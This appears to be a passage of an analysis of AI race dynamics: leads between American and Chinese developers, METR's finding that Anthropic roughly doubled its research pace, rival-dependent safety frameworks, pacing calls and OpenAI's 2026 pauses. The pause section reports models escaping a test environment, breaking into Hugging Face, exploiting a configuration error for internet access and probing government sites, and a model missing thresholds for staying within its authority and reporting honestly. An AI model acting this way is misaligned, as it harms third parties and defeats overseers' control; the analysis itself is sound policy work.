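Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The estimate measures how long Chinese developers took to match the leading American score on an index that combines many benchmarks. It covers only released models, and the period it averages ended just as progress at one of the leading American companies was speeding up. Currie's figure for the American advantage, that computing power costs China 1.6 times as much, measures an input to research,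 not the capability of the models.

How dangerous a lead of a given number of months is depends on how much time a follower could save by being reckless. Suppose that going from no risk to certain disaster would save a developer 12 months, and that each point of risk saves the same amount of time. A seven-month lead is then a head start of 0.58 in the linear model, and at an enmity of 0.6 the leader could deter the follower by taking a 3% risk of disaster. A one-month lead is a head start of only 0.08, and at the same enmity the leader would need to take an 86% risk. The 12 months is an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one, but the comparison suggests that an American company may have more to fear from a close American rival than from a Chinese one, unless its enmity towards the Chinese developer is much higher.

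The leads among the top American companies are harder to estimate, because release dates partly reflect how cautious each company is. OpenAI was already testing its Astra models internally on August 7, 2026, when it concluded that they might have critical hacking abilities. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but postponed it just before its developer conference on September 29, according to a Chinese account of that week, *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026). Anyone judging OpenAI by its released products would have underestimated its progress.

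The same problem affects estimates of how fast a company is moving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the company made one sudden jump and otherwise progressed at its usual rate. He thinks that argument is untenable once the internal models are included.

Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but the first has an internal model five months ahead of its release and the second has one two months ahead. The first company's real lead is three months. If it then delays its next release but continues its research, it will seem to fall behind without losing any of that lead. Delaying a release is therefore a very different sacrifice from stopping research, which uses up a head start.

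### Whether AI-assisted research makes a lead grow

A developer with better AI can use it to speed up its research, which might turn a small lead into a large one. The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

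Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

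When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. The assessment covers one company, so it can't show whether the gap between companies is growing.

Whether faster research lengthens a lead also depends on the unit used to measure the lead. In the example below, one unit is the progress a developer made in a month before research sped up. The leader starts six units ahead and doubles its speed immediately.

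| When the follower doubles its speed | Lead after a year, in units of progress | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 | 18 months |
| Six months after the leader | 12 | 6 months |
| At the same time as the leader | 6 | 3 months |

If a developer with a six-month lead doubles its rate of progress, and the follower does the same on reaching that capability six months later, the lead in capability doubles but the lead in time stays at six months. If both double their rate at once, perhaps because the leader sells its best research tools to everyone, the lead in time halves. Acceleration gives the leader more time for testing only if the follower doesn't get an equal boost by the time it reaches the same capability.

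Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, uses a range of two to three times. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding better methods, so effective labour must rise by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also become harder to find, her rough estimate is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

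By the same calculation, if labour and experiments matter equally, a follower whose AI multiplies its labour by 2.5 could keep up with a leader whose AI multiplies its labour by 10 by having four times as much computing power for experiments. A lead in models may therefore not grow if the follower has more chips. And because ideas get harder to find, AI must provide ever more help just to sustain the faster pace.

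Research is only one way a lead could grow. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models two competing economies. A leader with better AI can deploy it more widely, learn from that deployment, and invest the income in more hardware. But the follower can copy the technology, and the leader may find it hard to expand quickly. In thousands of simulations, some leads fade, while others, even small ones, compound into extreme dominance. AI that rapidly improves itself is enough to produce lasting dominance, but deployment and reinvestment can also produce it.

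In a simplified version, if feedback adds 30% a year to a lead and imitation removes 50%, only a third of the lead remains after five years. If feedback adds 70% instead, the lead grows to two and a half times its original size. In that case, each unit of progress that the leader gives up today reduces its lead by two and a half units five years later, which discourages an early pause. The follower also has more reason to take risks early, since Sytsma finds that the follower's efforts to stop the leader's advance become less effective as the gap widens.

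A compounding lead doesn't necessarily make the race safer. If it brings permanent dominance, losing is worse, which raises enmity, and in the linear model the danger depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity. Sytsma's model can't show whether a compounding lead makes the race safer, because it assumes that AGI works reliably and never escapes control.

Anthropic acts as though its knowledge is worth protecting. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusion about the company's speed. That may be nearly enough for firms that will limit their speed only as long as their rivals do, because they need to know whether a rival is speeding up but not how. However, they have to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the redacted evidence.

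### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies publish safety frameworks that describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous. When a promise depends on what competitors do, the company is in effect stating its best response to them.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose capabilities reach the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. These rules depend on the model's capabilities, regardless of which developer is ahead. But the April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

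In the linear model, a leader can keep this last promise and still win, while a follower would have to break it or lose. The model's leader takes risks to stay in front, but OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that its own safeguards protect the world less once someone else has released an equally dangerous system. That argument makes sense only if more than one developer's AI can cause a disaster.

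In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind also warned that it might adopt the framework's protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. This is the attitude of a player in a trust dilemma, who is willing to be careful only if the others are too.

In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. In the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Making delay depend on a lead agrees with the 2013 model but conflicts with the pacing model, in which a longer lead can make the leader less willing to wait.

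Such a promise works only if a company can tell that it is ahead. When the best models are internal, two close rivals could each honestly believe that the other might be ahead, and neither would have to slow down. If both companies had made the same promise and could see each other's progress, at least one would usually meet the condition.

The companies also judge for themselves whether their conditions are met, and the judgement can be close. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the report, Anthropic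 put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

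### The calls for pacing

By mid-August 2026 the frontier AI companies had all adopted the word "pacing" and signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei published his own call for pacing in September, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

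We can't tell from these statements which game the companies are playing. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, each side prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so each would be sincere in calling for restraint. The games differ in what a company does once its rivals have slowed down, and no company had faced that choice when the statements were made. A leader may also favor a joint slowdown to keep its lead. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including Cory Doctorow, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

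METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace of development came awkwardly after Amodei's call for restraint, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the two together. METR compared the year from October 2025 with earlier years, and most of that year had passed before Amodei published his essay. The finding therefore shows that Anthropic was accelerating when he called for restraint, and that acceleration was part of his reason for the call. It can't show whether the company changed course afterwards.

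### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. The first pause followed an incident in July, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any task that could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored tasks one by one. The preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking abilities emerged after that incident. When OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on August 18, many Astra workloads were also still paused until they met new security standards, and safety research was to resume first.

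In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after another containment failure. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

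The two stoppages lasted about 25 days in total. If OpenAI had made no progress on those days, it would have lost about 12% of a seven-month lead over Chinese developers, but most of a one-month lead over an American rival. The actual loss was probably smaller because other research continued, though the longer delays to particular workloads add to it. A pause of this length is therefore weak evidence that a company would give up a large part of its lead.

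Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not reciprocate in August. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

But this was a poor test of whether a rival would respond to restraint. OpenAI described the two-week halt in the past tense, so Anthropic may have learned of it only after it ended. In the models, a pause can influence a rival only if the rival sees it in time and expects it to last. Anthropic might also have slowed some internal work without announcing it, or might have gone faster if OpenAI had not paused. Nobody outside the companies can check either possibility.

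OpenAI's motives are also uncertain. Altman said that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety, which is close to the rule a firm follows in the pacing model. The first pause also fits the framework's requirement for safeguards while a Critical model is being developed. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. 梁 reports that some bank analysts thought the later postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra made commercial sense, because a harmful incident could lead to customer claims, regulatory penalties and a lasting loss of trust.

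Such costs fall mainly on the company that causes the incident, so a developer might stop to avoid them even if it didn't care about a disaster that would also harm its rivals. It might also keep racing when the danger is large but unlikely to cause an embarrassing incident before any disaster. In both pauses, OpenAI reacted to something that had already gone wrong. There is no public sign that the size of its lead affected either decision, and it's unclear whether it was the leader or the follower at the time.

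OpenAI also protected its income while it held Astra back. GPT-6.1 Astra performed much better at complex reasoning but missed the company's safety thresholds for staying within its authority and for telling users clearly what it had done. At the same conference, OpenAI introduced Dots, an agent that keeps working while its user is offline, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched Astra at coding and computer use for a fifth of the price. Customers who could buy Sol had less reason to switch to a rival, so OpenAI lost less by postponing Astra than a developer in the one-shot models would lose by delaying in the race to AGI.

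### Whether leaders spend their leads on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States needs a healthy lead so that it can "cash in" part of it, if necessary, to get safety right. On this view, a developer in a close race has no time to spare, however much it cares about safety. The linear model supports this argument, and Lifland's proposal for American caution relies on the same idea.

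Sceptics doubt that a company with a lead would use it this way. Axios warns that there is "no assurance" that either OpenAI or Anthropic will give itself enough time before moving forward, even if the August pause was a good sign. Freedman expects the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, is more hopeful and sees the pause as a possible guide for the future. She takes pacing to mean giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because it has to.

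Aschenbrenner claims that a lead gives a developer room to be cautious, while the sceptics claim that companies may not use that room. Both can be true, depending on whether a developer cares only about finishing first, as in the 2013 race, or also earns more the further ahead it is, as in the pacing model. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models and were both preparing to go public at the time of the Axios article, which puts them closer to the pacing model. A government project with no customers might be closer to the 2013 race.

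Anthropic's acceleration doesn't show whether it uses its lead for safety either, because if AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities work, a company can move twice as fast and keep the same balance between the two. An outsider would have to see how the company divides its researchers and computing power, and whether that division changes as its lead does. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.
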